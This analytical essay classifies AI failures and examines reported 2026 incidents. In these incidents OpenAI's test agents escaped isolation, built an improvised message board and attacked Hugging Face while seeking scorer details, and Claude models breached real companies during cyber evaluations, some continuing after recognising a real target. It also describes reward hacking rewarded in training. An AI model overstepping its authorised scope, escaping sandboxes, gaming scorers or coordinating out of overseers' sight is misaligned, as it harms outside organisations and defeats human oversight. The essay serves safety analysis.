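|---|---|---|
| A power-grid agent with wrong maintenance records overloads the same line in every run | 0 | Yes, if it aims to keep the power on |
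| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin in every run | 0 | No, if its goal is to reach the end of the level |
| An agent with the right goal clicks the wrong button and deletes a file in one run in ten | 0.9 | Yes |
| An agent tries to steal a file in every run and succeeds in one run in ten | 0.9 | No |

The power-grid agent has a steady gap in its knowledge. Google DeepMind would also call its failure a mistake, but the error repeats, so it counts as bias. The agent that steals files has a harmful goal and carries it out unreliably, so its error is mostly variance. If it became more skilled and succeeded nine times in ten, its error-incoherence would fall to 0.1 even though its goal hadn't changed. Engineers could avoid this problem by scoring attempts instead of successes, since the agent tries every time. But to recognise an attempt, they would again have to work out what the agent was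 trying to do, which is difficult.

Bias can also come from the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts:

bias = departure of the model from the training objective + departure of the training objective from what people intended

The boat in CoastRunners, which earned its points by going in circles, shows a large gap between the training objective and the intended goal. It fails in the same way every time if the target is to finish the race, but its circling is not an error if the target is a high score, as under the loss definition. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind. Where the objective is faulty, they worry that this gap will come to account for most of the error, because greater capability reduces both the variance and the model's departure from its training objective. They therefore consider research on faulty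 objectives relatively more important if their results hold.

Whether an error repeats matters most to engineers when they decide how to look for it. If an agent always overloads a certain line in a given situation, one realistic test of that situation will reveal the fault. If it does so in one run in 1,000, 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and operators can expect about ten overloads in the first 10,000 runs.

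## AI agents that breached real companies during tests

Developers test AI agents in isolated environments so that failures don't harm anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed tests in which the isolation had failed and agents had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computers, so they had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have and asked for attacks, though not on anyone outside the test.

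### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of tests called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret piece of text, the *flag*. Each agent was told to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, and OpenAI intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Within days, about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its internal systems.

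OpenAI called these actions unintended in its August 2026 technical report. It had wanted to test whether a model could find and exploit a weakness through its own skill.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' written reasoning during six days' work at the company. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports strong evidence that agents often knew they were going beyond their task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the practice target. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none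 did.

This contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026), which said in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They went looking for information about how this scorer worked, and hoped to find it at Hugging Face. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags.

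Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. Wijk and colleagues concluded that a wish to understand the scorer seemed to be the main motive, whereas OpenAI describes agents trying to find the answers online. The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked. The counts are also uncertain, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify the motives and had no time to check its work carefully.

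The other was an internal research model, which powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that similar behaviour had been rewarded. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common as training went on, as did attempts to get round the limits of the training environment. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account.

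The choice of tasks also contributed. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

### The breaches by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. These models also had to find a flag. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But they did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,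 the company that supplied the test environment.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs, eventually recognised in each that the system was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model hadn't known existed. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
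- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and ended the attack.

A model recognised a real target in five of the six runs and stopped in one. The model that stopped was the newest, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It says the runs that continued did so because the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its descriptions of the individual runs give that reasoning for only two of the four Opus runs. Anthropic also doesn't discuss what the models' training rewarded, which is a large omission compared with OpenAI's account.

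In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents, which by then numbered four. A wider search had found no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, and The Next Web concluded in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four separate model failures.

The shared supplier explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus carried on once it knew where it was. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so those actions can't be blamed on a connection that should have been closed.

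### Accidents for the engineers, but not always for the agents

| Definition | Attack on Hugging Face | Breaches by Claude models disclosed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's definition | Accident | Accident |
| Model's definition, intention test | Not an accident, because the agents meant to get in | Accident while the model believed the target was simulated |
| Model's definition, endorsement test | Depends on what the agents wanted | Probably an accident for Mythos 5 and the research model, unclear for Opus 4.7 |
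| Loss definition | Probably not an accident, because training had rewarded similar behaviour | Undecided without the training rewards |
| Generalisation view | Poor fit, because the behaviour had already appeared in training | Plausible, but undecided without the training record |

The endorsement test is whether the result was good by the agent's own goals. If an agent that attacked Hugging Face wanted only to pass its test, the attack was a blunder, since it already had the flag and only needed to submit it. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. An agent that wanted to gather knowledge and tools for the group might consider the attack a partial success. The 700 agents could have included both kinds.

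There is better evidence that Mythos 5's breach was a mistake. Before acting, it wrote that the action would be wrong on the real internet. Unless that statement misrepresents its goals, the breach was a mistake by its own standard. Anthropic's account includes no such statement from Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's persistence could mean either that it misunderstood the exercise or that its only goal was to capture the flag.

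The loss definition requires a score. Suppose a correct flag earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. On an impossible task, an agent that stops and says so scores 0. An agent that attacks another company scores 0 if it then runs out of time, and 1 if it submits a flag it obtained by cheating. Any cutoff that counts both attacks as accidents also counts the honest report as one. OpenAI's own findings suggest that some of its training had this fault, because it rewarded the result without accounting for how the agent got it.

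The generalisation view fits the Claude breaches better. Attacking every machine within reach is correct in a sealed exercise but harmful outside one, so a model could have learned good behaviour for the first situation and wrongly applied it in the second. OpenAI's agents had already learned the bad behaviour, but one part of their conduct looks like faulty generalisation. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this is where their habit of cooperating through improvised channels began.

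Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes would class the Hugging Face attack as misalignment, because training partly caused it. The Claude models got their false belief from the prompt, which suggests a mistake, but Mythos 5 also explained away good evidence against it, which was a fault in the model.

### Repairing the test, the training or the aims

Before the attack, OpenAI tried to repair the test environment, which is the obvious remedy if a breach is an accident of that environment. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service they were using as a message board. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased their messages, and blocked the routes they had exploited. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

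The repair failed partly because it was incomplete, and a better barrier might have held. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the period when agents had the earlier board and internet access. The model had therefore already learned to look for such openings when it worked in the repaired environment, and closing one of them did not remove that habit.

Fixing the test setup would have done more to prevent the Claude breaches. Closing the connection would have stopped all six runs, and Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have been enough. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgment is fair for the research model, which stopped when it understood its situation, but too generous to Opus 4.7, which would need different training even if no future test had an open connection.

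OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both companies ended up using all three kinds of remedy, in different proportions:

| Remedy | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the test environment | Restricted network access, added independent barriers and paused work that didn't meet the new standard | Stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, then strengthened isolation and monitoring and set requirements for partners |
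| Change the training | Began extending rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and cheating across more of its training | Promised more training against the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone |
| Treat the model's aims as the problem | Shut down the research model and its derivatives, and expanded monitoring of written reasoning | Assessed the models' alignment and agreed to an independent investigation by METR |

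The repairs disrupted work at both companies. In late August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold until it could move them to safer environments. At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic told Axios it had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation.

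It is still unclear whether the research model had a lasting harmful aim. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A model with a fixed aim of breaking out should be harder to dissuade. But the original instructions also forbade other approaches, and many agents spent days trying to get round that rule. The result shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not whether the aim changed or the model merely had less reason to act on it.

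To answer that, investigators would have to run the model under varied conditions and trace the behaviour back through its training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to have this kind of access, including to training data, after the worst incidents. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

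### Harm that developers could see coming

The blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the attack accidental in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted it. It was also an accident under the engineer's definition. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

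David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects to dividing AI risk into accident and misuse because "accident" can cover harm that developers foresaw and accepted. If a company knowingly takes a risk for its research and causes a disaster it did not intend, the disaster counts as an accident, as would one that nobody could have predicted.

Suppose a company estimates that its tests have a 10% chance each month of breaching somebody else's systems, and it runs them for a year. The chance of at least one breach is:

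1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The company does not intend any of these breaches, so each one is an accident under the engineer's definition. But its managers should expect one to happen, and the people harmed never agreed to take that risk.

OpenAI's conduct only partly fits Krueger's description. Its staff knew that agents were escaping their limits, but its report contains no evidence that anyone expected them to attack another company. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the messages were, so it missed a warning rather than knowingly accepting the harm. Anthropic did not know that the connection was open, though it acknowledges that careful checks beforehand would have helped reveal it. Neither company could claim to be unaware of the risk if the same thing happened again.

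There is still a good case for calling these breaches accidents. Remedies for misuse are aimed at users, such as refusing dangerous requests or closing accounts, and they would have been useless here because no user wanted the breaches. Calling something an accident also doesn't have to excuse anyone. Plane crash investigators use the word and still examine the decisions of the airline and the manufacturer. The 2016 definition already included harm from builders who weren't careful enough. Anthropic took a similar approach when it described its review as blameless but planned its repairs as if it alone were responsible.

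Krueger's objection is strongest when the word appears alone, as in a headline. In an incident report, engineers can address it by recording whether anyone intended the harm and, separately, what they knew about the danger before going ahead.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) uses "accidental" in much the same way as the engineer's definition. It applies the word to unintended harm and adds that the word implies neither random action nor a general malfunction. A system can do its assigned task well and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid. By contrast, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the Claude breaches to a malfunction of the models. It's hard to see what malfunctioned when a model looked for a flag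 wherever it could, as its prompt allowed.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a condition for a faulty objective:

at least one of the best-scoring policies is not an acceptable policy

The flag example meets this condition, because cheating on an impossible task scores better than reporting the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the condition identifies a possible defect in the objective and doesn't predict what a trained system will do. Many of OpenAI's agents believed that a stricter scorer was watching, and this belief made them behave worse.

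Their paper can also accommodate Krueger's concern. It treats organisational failure and competitive pressure as routes to catastrophe, along with misuse and autonomous misalignment, and allows several of these to contribute to one event. The decision in June to let the tests continue could then count as an organisational failure, while the attack in July would still be accidental.
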